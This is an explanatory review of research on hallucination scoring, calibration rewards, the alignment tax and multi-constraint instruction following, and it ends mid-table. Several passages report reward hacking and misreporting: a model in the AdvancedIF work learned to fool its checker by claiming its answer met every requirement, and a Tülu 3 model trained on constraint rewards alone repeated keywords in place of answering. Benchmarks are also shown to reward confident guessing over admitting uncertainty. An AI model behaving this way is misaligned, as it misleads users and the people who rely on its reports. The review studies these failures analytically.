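Most tests don't reward a model for saying it is unsure, even if it can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average, which is more than the model would get for "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

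p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, an error costs 1 point. With a threshold of 75%, it costs 3. (The paper gives 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) "I don't know" scores 0 throughout.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
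| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Penalizing wrong answers can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. The second model scores higher without a penalty, 70 to 60, but a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer lowers its score to 40.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at best. They think that adding a few specialised tests for hallucinations (plausible but false statements) won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

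The false statements start in pretraining, however, rather than with guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces errors even from error-free text. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong. Moving a chat model back towards its pretrained version can therefore improve its calibration without making it truthful.

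### Rewarding accurate confidence

The account of guessing is mostly an argument about incentives. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested what happens when the reward changes. Their method, RLCR, has the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

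With a reward like this, the model gains nothing by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence q equals p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right. With a logarithmic penalty, another common way to score confidence, a deliberate error can score higher. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn at most about −0.31 on average, while a certain error with zero confidence would earn 0.

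Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy (%) | Other ECE |
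|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lost less than a point of accuracy. On the other datasets it was the most accurate and the best calibrated, although its ECE of 0.21 is still large.

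The model trained only for correctness got the figures it would get by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. It was right 63% of the time, and its calibration error was 0.37, the gap between its accuracy and 100%. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell during training only because its accuracy rose. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.50 compared with 0.69 for RLCR.

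The untrained model's ECE of 0.53 is much higher than the 0.06 that Hu and colleagues measured for the same pretrained model. The two studies used different questions and also measured confidence differently. Hu and colleagues used the probability the model gave to an option, while Damani and colleagues asked the model to write its confidence as a number. A model's probabilities can be well calibrated even if the confidence it states is not.

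RLCR doesn't teach a model to decline to answer, because even a poor guess with accurate confidence earns a slightly positive reward on average. An application would have to set its own confidence threshold and withhold answers below it. For maths, Damani and colleagues also tried a version that began with supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. It had the best calibration but also an alignment tax, as its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly.

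### Guessing in current models

Some tests now penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions. Its index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and gives zero when a model declines to answer, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. This matches the penalty of 1 in the earlier table.

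The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which covers only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 53%, but its hallucination rate was 88%, meaning that when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. It gave wrong answers to about 41% of all questions and declined only about 6%.

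A year later the leading models differed widely. Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second overall but had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the firm gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. (The overall ranking depends on settings too. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the top models tie if Claude Fable 5.2 runs below its maximum effort.)

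A model that gets 60% of questions right and has a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to about 24% of all questions, not 59%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so reports need to give accuracy alongside the rate.

The rate also doesn't fall steadily as models improve. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was then 8 points higher. These figures can't show how much of the change came from feedback training.

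### A geometric account of the tax

Researchers usually measure an alignment tax by training a model and then testing what it lost. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a way to predict the tax before training.

At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that moving in one direction in this space makes the model safer and that moving in another makes it better at some task. Training can shift the point by a distance of at most B. If α is the angle between the two directions, the largest safety gain ΔS for a given change in capability ΔC is

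ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Suppose B is 1 and the angle is 120°, so the two directions partly oppose each other. The largest possible safety gain is 1, and it lowers capability by 0.5. If capability is held fixed, the largest possible safety gain is 0.87. At 90° the directions are independent, and the full safety gain of 1 leaves capability unchanged.

Young defines the tax rate for one capability as cos² α, the squared overlap between the directions. Squaring removes the sign, so the rate is 0.25 at both 120° and 60°, even though at 60° the largest safety gain raises capability by 0.5. At zero, the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. Young describes an angle near zero as the hardest case, in which safety gains reduce capability almost one for one, but the severe conflict is at 180°. Predicting which abilities training will damage would require the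 signed overlap.

The paper contains no new experiments. Young says that earlier findings fit the theory but are not evidence for it, because many other theories would fit them too. The theory assumes small changes and average behaviour, so it doesn't cover attacks designed to make a model misbehave.

Two results from other papers are hard to reconcile with Young's model. In that model, averaging the weights produces a fraction of the full shift, so capability should change in proportion and an average could never outperform both of the models it combines. Several averages of Gemma-3-12B did outperform both. Real training may change the weights too much for a linear approximation to hold.

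Young also predicts that some overlaps occur only because models have limited space and will shrink in larger models, and gives translation as a likely example. In the InstructGPT experiments, reinforcement learning without pretraining text lowered translation scores by 10.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 9.8 at 6 billion and 14.8 at 175 billion. The drop was largest in the largest model, but this isn't a direct test of the prediction, because OpenAI was training mainly for helpfulness and nobody measured the angles.

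### When values shift together

Alignment can also change a model's values in ways its developers didn't intend. Chen and Shen (2026) look for such changes in *Value Alignment Tax*, using ten values from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, including security, tradition, power and hedonism. Their dataset has 29,568 combinations of a scene, a value and an action that expresses or suppresses the value. Models rated the actions from 1 to 5 before and after an attempt to strengthen or weaken one value.

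Chen and Shen calculate how much each value shifted in each case, then correlate the shifts for every pair of values. They combine the sizes of these correlations into an overall tax, which ranged from 0.09 to 0.15 for four models steered by examples in the prompt. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the values most strongly linked to others.

These links appear weak. The published formula would give at least 1 if it included each value's perfect correlation with itself, so the reported figures presumably leave that out. If that is the only difference, the typical correlation between two values is about 0.03 to 0.05. The tax also hardly varied with the size of the intended change. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had a tax of 0.13 when its target value moved by 0.83 points, and GPT-4o-mini had the same tax when its target moved by 0.06.

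Chen and Shen also trained Qwen3-4B to give less weight to power. They write that supervised fine-tuning achieved a higher gain than DPO with a modest rise in tax, but in their table its best gain was 0.029, compared with 0.125 for DPO, and four of its six saved versions moved in the wrong direction. Because the gains are so unequal, the comparison can't show which method causes fewer side effects for the same improvement.

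The word "tax" is also misleading, because the measure counts any shared movement between values, good or bad. If training a model to be honest also made it fairer, the tax would rise. OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits, in which training on health conversations also reduced deception, could likewise produce a high tax. Chen and Shen's framework includes a more useful measure for finding harm: the average change in each of the other values per unit of change in the target value. Its sign shows whether the other value moved in the same direction as the target or the opposite one.

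## Instruction following: meeting every constraint at once

Users often state several requirements in one request, such as asking for a summary that has three paragraphs, no bullet points and fewer than 100 words. A program can check many of these requirements, so they offer a fairly clean test of whether a model can meet them all at once or only separately.

ComplexIF, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues published in 2026, tests this in conversations. To build a task, they take a request from an older benchmark and have a language model remove everything about the form of the answer, leaving only a topic. One model then plays the user and another the assistant, for 4 to 10 user turns. The user's opening message includes a format constraint, and later messages may add one or two more. One constraint requires the last word of each sentence to become the first word of the next. The model being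 tested reads the conversation and writes only the final reply, which must meet every constraint.

Some combinations of topic and constraints may be impossible. Xu and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 write up to eight final replies for each task, and kept the task only if at least one reply met every constraint. A task that passes this filter is possible but may still be very hard. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, the task would pass 57% of the time with eight replies.

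After rebalancing, 1,245 of these tasks remained. A separate set of 1,471 tasks covers qualities such as tone and persona, with an average of 6.8 criteria per task. AI judges check most of those criteria.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models, met every format constraint on 48.4% of tasks, while the average was 25.1%. Many of the constraints are hard to meet even on their own. For example, twelve of the models made 369 attempts at a 26-sentence story whose sentences start with the letters A to Z in order, and no attempt succeeded.

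### Do failures simply multiply?

The table shows averages over the 14 models. The last two columns give the joint pass rate expected if passes were independent, calculated from the published figures. The first of these columns uses the average rate per constraint, and the second uses each model's own rate.

| Constraints | Tasks | Rate per constraint (%) | Joint pass rate (%) | Independent, average rate (%) | Independent, each model's rate (%) |
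|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 573 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| 2 | 457 | 40.1 | 20.5 | 16.1 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 215 | 37.6 | 12.5 | 5.3 | 6.2 |

A task's pass rate shrinks as constraints are added, but more slowly than the roughly multiplicative decline that Xu and colleagues describe. With three constraints, the joint rate is twice what multiplication predicts, even when the prediction uses each model's own rate. In their appendix, every model exceeds the prediction, by about 3 points with two constraints and 6 with three.

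An answer that meets one constraint is more likely to meet the rest than one that fails it. A model that had learned to combine constraints would produce this pattern, but so would differences between models and between tasks.

Differences between models account for about one point, the gap between the last two columns. Differences between tasks could account for the rest. Suppose a model meets each constraint 62% of the time on half the tasks and 18% of the time on the other half, and that within each half, meeting one constraint doesn't change the chance of meeting another. Overall, the model then meets each constraint 40% of the time. It meets two constraints together 20.8% of the time and three together 12.2% of the time, almost exactly what Xu and colleagues observed.

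The real tasks do differ that much. In one analysis, 36% of the tasks went unsolved by all 14 models. If all the tasks had been equally hard for any given model, that figure would have been about 2%. Xu and colleagues also attribute the clustering to shared difficulty. Each model gave only one answer per task, so the data can't show whether any link between constraints would remain within a single task.

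### Does each constraint get harder?

Xu and colleagues also conclude that adding constraints doesn't make each one harder to meet, since the success rate per constraint stays between 33.4% and 40.1%. The filter weakens this conclusion because it keeps a task with three constraints only if one reply met all three. It is therefore more likely to remove very hard constraints, and pairs that interfere with each other, as the number of constraints per task grows. This may be why models met constraints more often in pairs than alone.

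Other tests did find that each constraint becomes harder to meet as more are added. In Vasileva's test, which excluded logically impossible combinations but not those that a strong model had failed, the average pass rate per constraint fell from about 71% with one constraint to 41% with eight. Even a smaller drop can matter. When Harada and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it followed about 90% of instructions given one at a time, averaged over 15 types, and 85% when given ten at once. If passes were independent, that drop alone would lower the chance of following all ten from about 36% to 20%.

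In Vasileva's tests, models met all eight constraints 5.7% of the time. If passes were independent, a rate of 41% per constraint would give less than 0.1%. Much of the difference probably comes from averaging models with very different success rates. With six constraints, GPT-5.5 still met all of them at least half the time. If it met all eight 45% of the time, it would contribute 3 of the 5.7 percentage points even if the other 14 models always failed. Vasileva found that failures are nearly independent by measuring each model separately, so these averages don't contradict that finding.

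Some pairs of instructions seem to conflict. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested all 231 pairs of 22 instructions. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as requiring both valid JSON (a strict data format) and markdown headers. Of the remaining pairs, about 12% failed far more often than the rates for the individual instructions predicted. The exact share is doubtful because the paper's 95% interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6%, which excludes its own estimate.

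In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report that some constraints help each other and others conflict. They gave five models writing tasks with up to 20 constraints and measured how often a response met both constraints in a pair. That rate shows a conflict only when compared with how often responses met each of the two constraints.

### Reasoning, retries and the order of constraints

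Letting a model reason before it answers helped a great deal in ComplexIF. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's joint pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6%, and the 9B version's from 16.0% to 28.0%. GPT-OSS 120B scored 12.7% at low reasoning effort and 23.1% at high effort. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5 27B scored only about 7 points higher than the 4B version.

The cost was much longer output, from about 700 tokens per answer to between 5,300 and 6,100 for the two Qwen models.

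These results also affect the ranking of the 14 models. Xu and colleagues ran the proprietary models with reasoning on and most of the open models with it off. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B would have come second, just ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash on 36.2%.

Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan for the constraints and check them before answering. But they give only overall joint rates for these runs, and 46% of the tasks have a single constraint, so reasoning may have helped models meet individual constraints without helping them meet several at once.

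Vasileva got less from simpler methods. Asking models to plan before writing didn't increase the number of constraints they could handle. Letting them correct their answers, or taking the best of five attempts, increased it by only one or two. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, rewriting the whole set of instructions before use raised the share of them that GPT-5-mini followed by 11 points, but made no clear difference for the strongest model.

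A model could also fail by losing information about what the user asked for earlier. Xu and colleagues found no sign of this. Models met constraints from the opening message as often as constraints from just before the final reply, and they did no worse in ten-turn conversations than in four-turn ones. The test may be easy, because the earlier replies came from a strong model. In a published example, those replies already follow the rules, which gives the tested model a pattern to copy. Xu and colleagues add that performance did decline on another benchmark, which used 50-turn conversations.

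Purpura and colleagues found that, within a single list, some models favoured constraints near the start and others favoured those near the end. Vasileva shuffled the order and found that it had almost no effect.

### How much the judge matters

Models look much better on ComplexIF's criteria for tone, persona and content than on its format constraints. They met 90.6% of these criteria on average, and their joint pass rates ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. But the scores depend on which model judges the answers. For the same answers, the average joint pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5.

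The judges disagreed about only 6% to 7% of the criteria they marked, but small disagreements build up in a joint rate.

Here too, a response that meets one criterion is more likely to meet the others. On tasks with 15 to 20 criteria, models met 84% of the criteria. If passes were independent, responses would meet every criterion about 9% of the time on average, based on each model's own pass rate. They did so 28% of the time, though there were only 24 such tasks. The judge may also have contributed to this pattern, because it marked all of a task's criteria at once, and a good overall impression could have raised several verdicts together.

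Claude Opus 4.6 came first on this part of the benchmark. It had written the tasks, supplied the replies that got them through the filter, and served as one of the three judges. It also came first under each of the other two judges, but it still had the advantage of being tested only on tasks it had already solved at least once.

### Should training reward partial success?

If users need every constraint met, the obvious reward is all-or-nothing. The usual alternative is a fractional reward, the share of constraints that an answer meets. An answer that meets six of eight constraints gets an all-or-nothing reward of 0 and a fractional reward of 0.75.

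In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta compared the two rewards and an equal mixture of them. They trained the model Llama 4 Maverick by reinforcement learning, with another model checking each answer against a list of criteria. They tested it on a benchmark, also called AdvancedIF, that has 1,645 prompts with criteria written by people. An answer passes only if it meets all the criteria for its prompt.

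| Reward | Complex requests (%) | Instructions from earlier turns (%) | System prompts (%) | Published average (%) | Average over all prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 | 50.7 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 | 57.3 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| Mixture | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

He et al. conclude that the stricter reward works best, followed by the mixture and then the fractional reward. But the mixture's published average of 55.7% is wrong. Its three scores average 52.8%, which puts the mixture last.

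The all-or-nothing reward's lead also depends on how the categories are averaged. The published average weights each category equally, although the category for earlier turns has almost twice as many prompts as the one for complex requests. Weighting every prompt equally, as in the last column, reduces the lead over the fractional reward from 4.5 points to 2.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

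The fractional reward raised the score on instructions from earlier turns by 13 points and lowered the score on complex requests by 11. The difference between the rewards doesn't obviously explain why the scores moved in opposite directions, and the table gives only one result for each reward.

One of the two reasons He and colleagues offer for their result is that an all-or-nothing reward trains the model to meet every criterion, which is also what the benchmark measures. This match is also the main objection to the comparison, because a benchmark that counts only full passes favours a model trained for full passes. They don't report how many individual criteria each model met, so the fractional model may have met more of them.

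Their other reason is that the checker makes mistakes on individual criteria, which may add noise to a fractional reward. But such mistakes can distort an all-or-nothing reward more, since a single wrong verdict turns a full pass into a zero.

Early in the project, the model also learned to exploit the checker by adding claims that its answer met every requirement. He et al. stopped this by training a better checker and adding a criterion against such claims.

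#### How partial credit can stall training

There is a better theoretical reason to avoid partial credit in some cases. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that training can get stuck on mediocre answers. In the simplest version of their model, training raises an answer's score inside the model (which determines its probability) at a rate of

probability of the answer × (its reward − the current average reward)

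Suppose a model gives a half-right answer 50% of the time, a fully right answer 1% of the time and a useless answer otherwise. With rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.26. Each answer's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That rate is 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 for the half-right answer and 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074 for the fully right one. The half-right answer's score rises about 16 times as fast because the model gives that answer much more often.

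With an all-or-nothing reward, the average reward is 0.01. The fully right answer's score rises at a rate of 0.0099, and the half-right answer's score falls. Shang and colleagues conclude that partial credit can do harm when a model is initially much more likely to give partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

This calculation assumes that training accounts for every possible answer, but in practice training uses only the answers it samples. If 1% of answers are fully correct and the algorithm samples eight per prompt, about 92% of these groups of eight contain no fully correct answer, and an all-or-nothing reward provides no training signal from them. If 50% of answers are fully correct, fewer than 1% of groups have this problem.

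The strict reward may therefore have worked for He and colleagues because Llama 4 Maverick already passed about half of AdvancedIF's prompts before training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, also rewards only full passes, and its automatically checked instructions have just two to six constraints each.

#### A comparison on smaller models

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) compares the two rewards on three small models and reports results both for meeting all constraints at once and for individual constraints, which partly answers the objection to the AdvancedIF comparison. The table shows how often each model met all constraints at once.

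| Model | Reward | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) | AdvancedIF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No training | 83.4 | 31.0 | 44.3 |
| | Fractional | 84.3 | 32.3 | 46.0 |
| | All-or-nothing | 83.0 | 33.0 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No training | 69.7 | 25.9 | 29.5 |
| | Fractional | 78.6 | 28.2 | 30.9 |
| | All-or-nothing | 79.7 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No training | 70.6 | 21.8 | 33.4 |
| | Fractional | 68.2 | 23.8 | 36.3 |
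| | All-or-nothing | 76.2 | 24.2 | 35.3 |

The all-or-nothing reward gave a higher joint rate in seven of the nine comparisons. It also gave a higher rate on individual constraints in six of the nine, so its advantage doesn't come only from counting full passes. Most of the differences are small. The largest, on Llama, reflects a run with the fractional reward that became unstable partway through training.

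These figures also allow a rough test of whether the all-or-nothing reward teaches a model to combine requirements. If so, a model trained with it should have more full passes than a model trained with the fractional reward that meets the same share of individual criteria. On AdvancedIF, the two versions of Qwen3-4B met almost the same share of criteria (79.7% with the all-or-nothing reward and 79.8% with the fractional one), and the all-or-nothing version's full-pass rate was 1.3 points higher. The two versions of Llama both met about 73.5% of criteria, but the fractional version's full-pass rate was 1.0 point higher. The evidence is mixed, and both gaps are small.

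*Rubrics to Tokens* proposes keeping either reward and adding information about which words matter. An ordinary reward applies to the whole answer, so two answers that fail different constraints can get the same fractional score. The method trains another model to predict which tokens determine whether an answer meets a given constraint. If an answer uses a forbidden word, most of the extra penalty falls on that word. The method improved the joint rate in all 18 comparisons with ordinary training, nine for each reward, though some gains were tiny.

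#### Longer lists of requirements

The case for partial credit is stronger when full passes are rare. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues used a fractional reward to train small models on prompts with one to six constraints. On 500 of their own prompts, standard GRPO raised Gemma-2-2B's average score from 54.8% to 68.4% and its joint pass rate from 18.8% to 29.0%. If each prompt had four independent constraints, that rise in the average would lift the joint pass rate from 9% to 22%, so getting better at each constraint separately is enough to explain the gain.

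A fractional reward can also provide no training signal for GRPO. If every sampled answer meets one of four constraints, they all score 0.25 and none is above the group average. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues also compare each score with a fixed 0.5. Training then makes all of these answers less likely, although the comparison doesn't show which answers would be better. With this change, Gemma's joint rate reached 32.6%.

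Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) used much longer lists in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt. The best model on their public benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on 40.4% of tasks. They trained a much weaker model, Qwen3-4B, which met 57.9% of criteria before training. If it met each criterion independently at that rate, only about one answer in 30,000 would meet all 19 criteria, the median number in their data. Full passes would be more common if the met criteria clustered in the same answers, but an all-or-nothing reward would probably still have been zero almost every time.

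Training with a fractional reward on about 900 tasks raised the share of criteria met from 57.9% to 73.4% on tasks held back from training. The full-pass rate on AdvancedIF rose from 28.2% to 36.6%, so a fractional reward can improve a strict measure too. Mehta and colleagues don't report how many of the held-back tasks the trained model passed in full.

The experiment was a single training run, with no all-or-nothing run for comparison. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells data written by experts, and they describe AdvancedIF as independent of their own work. But He and colleagues used Surge to write AdvancedIF's prompts and criteria, so the two datasets may be more alike than Mehta and colleagues suggest.

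*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) takes another approach, removing the constraints an answer missed from the request so that the answer counts as a success. An answer that met three of four constraints becomes a correct answer to a request with only those three. This gives a model trained with an all-or-nothing reward more successes to learn from, but still no example that meets all four constraints.

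## Solving a task while following constraints

Xu and colleagues found with ComplexIF that models meet all their constraints less often as the number of constraints grows. A reply can also meet every constraint and still fail at the task. If a user asks for a maths solution in at least 18 sentences, a program that counts sentences will pass a wrong answer if it is long enough.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested whether constraints make models worse at the task itself. They collected tasks a model had already solved and described features of its correct answers, such as length or method. They then added these descriptions to the prompts as constraints and had the model try again.

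Failures on this test are easier to interpret than failures after a new demand. A new demand may be incompatible with the task or beyond the model's ability. Here, the model has already written an answer that solves the task and has the required features, so it could pass by repeating that answer.

Qi and colleagues checked 200 constraints by hand and found that 195 fitted the original answer. Each prompt in the main test had five constraints, so at that error rate about 12% of prompts would include at least one that the original answer didn't meet.

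### What SustainScore measures

Qi and colleagues call their measure SustainScore:

SustainScore = tasks solved both without and with the constraints / tasks solved without them

If a model solves 80 of 100 problems, and then solves 72 of those 80 with constraints added, its SustainScore is 90%. The 20 problems it failed at first don't count, even if it would solve some of them with the constraints, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 10%.

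SustainScore also doesn't measure whether the new answer meets the constraints. A model that ignored all of them and solved every task again would score 100%. The rate at which a model both solves the task and meets the constraints can't be higher than its SustainScore and may be much lower.

### How much the models lost

Qi and colleagues tested 21 models on 1,000 maths problems, 1,200 questions that each require several facts, and just over 300 coding tasks. The five constraints in each prompt covered length, keywords, method, style and structure. The table gives SustainScores for six of the models, next to their scores on IFEval, the test of explicit instructions.

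| Model | IFEval (%) | Maths (%) | Several facts (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.0 | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9 | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5 | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.6 | 86.5 | 58.4 | 51.2 |

Despite a high IFEval score of 90.9%, GPT-4.1 mini failed about half of the coding tasks it had previously solved.

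One of the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed was a school maths problem about the total number of crabs three people own. The answer had to have at least 18 sentences, clear headings and a step-by-step method, and could not use the word "metal". Claude correctly worked out that the three people own 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but added these up to 86 instead of 122.

Other failures occurred even though the model had solved the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote correct code for checking whether two intervals overlap. A constraint required the word "close" in a function or variable name, and Gemini put it in the name of the main function, which the task had already fixed, so the test program presumably couldn't find the function. Using the word in a variable name would have met the constraint and kept the required function name.

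### Which constraints did most damage

Qi and colleagues also tried each type of constraint alone on the 15 smaller models. The last row is the average of the same models' scores with all five constraints.

| Constraint | Maths (%) | Several facts (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 87.5 | 70.1 | 73.9 |
| Keywords | 89.0 | 73.2 | 70.0 |
| Style | 89.6 | 74.2 | 83.0 |
| Method | 90.4 | 74.9 | 86.9 |
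| Structure | 90.3 | 77.4 | 87.4 |
| All five | 87.0 | 68.4 | 63.9 |

Length and keyword constraints lowered scores the most, especially in code. In maths, the type of constraint made little difference. One constraint lowered maths scores by 10.6 points on average and all five lowered them by 13.0, which suggests that much of the loss came from changing the prompt at all. In code, the loss rose from about 20 points with one constraint to 36 with five.

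In a separate maths test with up to 16 required keywords, models met over 94% of the keyword constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

### Three explanations

A model might lose accuracy under constraints because it can't reliably combine the two demands, because it can but gives the constraint too much priority, or because the extra text distracts it. These explanations predict different results:

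- **Inability to combine:** The loss should persist when the model's priorities change. It should shrink in more capable models, or when a model can deal with the two demands one after the other.
- **Wrong priority:** The model should keep meeting the constraint while the task suffers. Changing what training rewards should recover much of the loss without making the model more capable.
- **Distraction:** A longer prompt with no constraints should cause a similar loss.

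#### Distraction by extra text

Qi and colleagues tested the last prediction by rewording maths problems to make them as long as the constrained prompts, without adding any information. Six models then solved 92.6% to 97.9% of the problems they had solved before. The average drop of 5.4 points, which Qi and colleagues call negligible, is about half of the 10.6 points the same models lost with constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.5's loss of 3.3 points on maths is within the range that rewording alone caused in these six models.

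Some of this loss comes from testing only on tasks the model has already solved. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems. It solves about 50, and those become the test set. If any change to a problem's wording amounts to a fresh attempt, the model will solve only about 25 of them again, even though its underlying accuracy hasn't changed.

The rewording test covered only maths. The losses were larger on questions that require several facts, but the models had solved only 13% to 45% of those to begin with, so many of their successes may have been borderline.

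*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) used a similar control for a different constraint, a request to answer in JSON with fields for each part of the reasoning. The control prompt asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. On 100 hard maths problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7% with a short prompt, 80.7% with the long prose prompt and 52.5% with the JSON prompt, so longer instructions accounted for 8 of the 36 points lost. For GPT-4o-mini, they accounted for about 9 of 28. Distraction explains part of the loss in these two models, but the format did more harm.

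#### Too much attention to constraints

Qi and colleagues looked for signs of wrong priorities inside the models. As a model writes each token, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The researchers took the smallest set of tokens that together received half of the attention, found the share of those tokens that belonged to constraints, and divided it by the constraints' share of the whole text. If constraints make up 10% of the text but 20% of the high-attention set, the score is 2.

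Across seven models on maths problems, failed answers had higher scores for attention to the constraints than successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end. This fits the idea that models give constraints too much priority, but it doesn't show that attention caused the failures. A model may attend more to the constraints because it is already failing to solve the problem. The score also tends to rise in longer answers, because the constraints become a smaller share of the text, so the gap could appear if failed answers were longer. A better test would be to reduce attention to the constraints and see whether accuracy recovers.

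Six models' average SustainScore on maths rose only from 89.4% to 89.9% when they were told in the prompt to prioritise a correct solution over the constraints. This is slight evidence against the priority explanation, although models may be unable to change their priorities on request.

Differences between training methods are harder to interpret. Within each of four model families, the version trained by reinforcement learning on maths had the highest SustainScore, 0.8 to 6.3 points above the standard chat version. Versions fine-tuned on long written reasoning scored no higher than the chat version in three families and 12 points lower in the fourth. Qi and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes models more robust. But the two models with the largest gains were much worse at following instructions than their chat versions, scoring 29.0% against 53.8% on IFEval in one family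 and 52.8% against 87.4% in the other. These models may have kept solving the maths problems by ignoring the constraints, which SustainScore can't detect.

### Training on constraints alone

Experiments that change the reward give stronger evidence about priorities. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model, Tülu 3, with GRPO. Programs checked whether its answers met constraints such as a word count, and the reward did not depend on how well it answered the request.

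The model learned to favour the constraints over the task. In one example, the task was to explain how a flower shop should set its prices, and the constraints were to include certain keywords, highlight text and write at least 972 words. The trained model answered with only the keywords, highlighted and repeated over and over.

Pyatkin and colleagues then added a preference reward, a score S from a general reward model. If V is the reward for meeting constraints, the total reward is:

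- V + 1 if V is above zero and S is above 7, roughly the average score
- V − 0.5 if V is above zero and S is 7 or less
- V if the answer earns nothing for constraints

This is a conditioned reward because quality counts only if the answer meets at least one constraint. It can still score a poor answer higher than a good one. If each constraint is worth one point, a poor answer that meets three constraints gets 2.5, while a good answer that meets one gets 2.

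The table shows the effect of both rewards. IFBench uses constraints that weren't in the training data, and in AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge compares models' answers to general requests.

| Training | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
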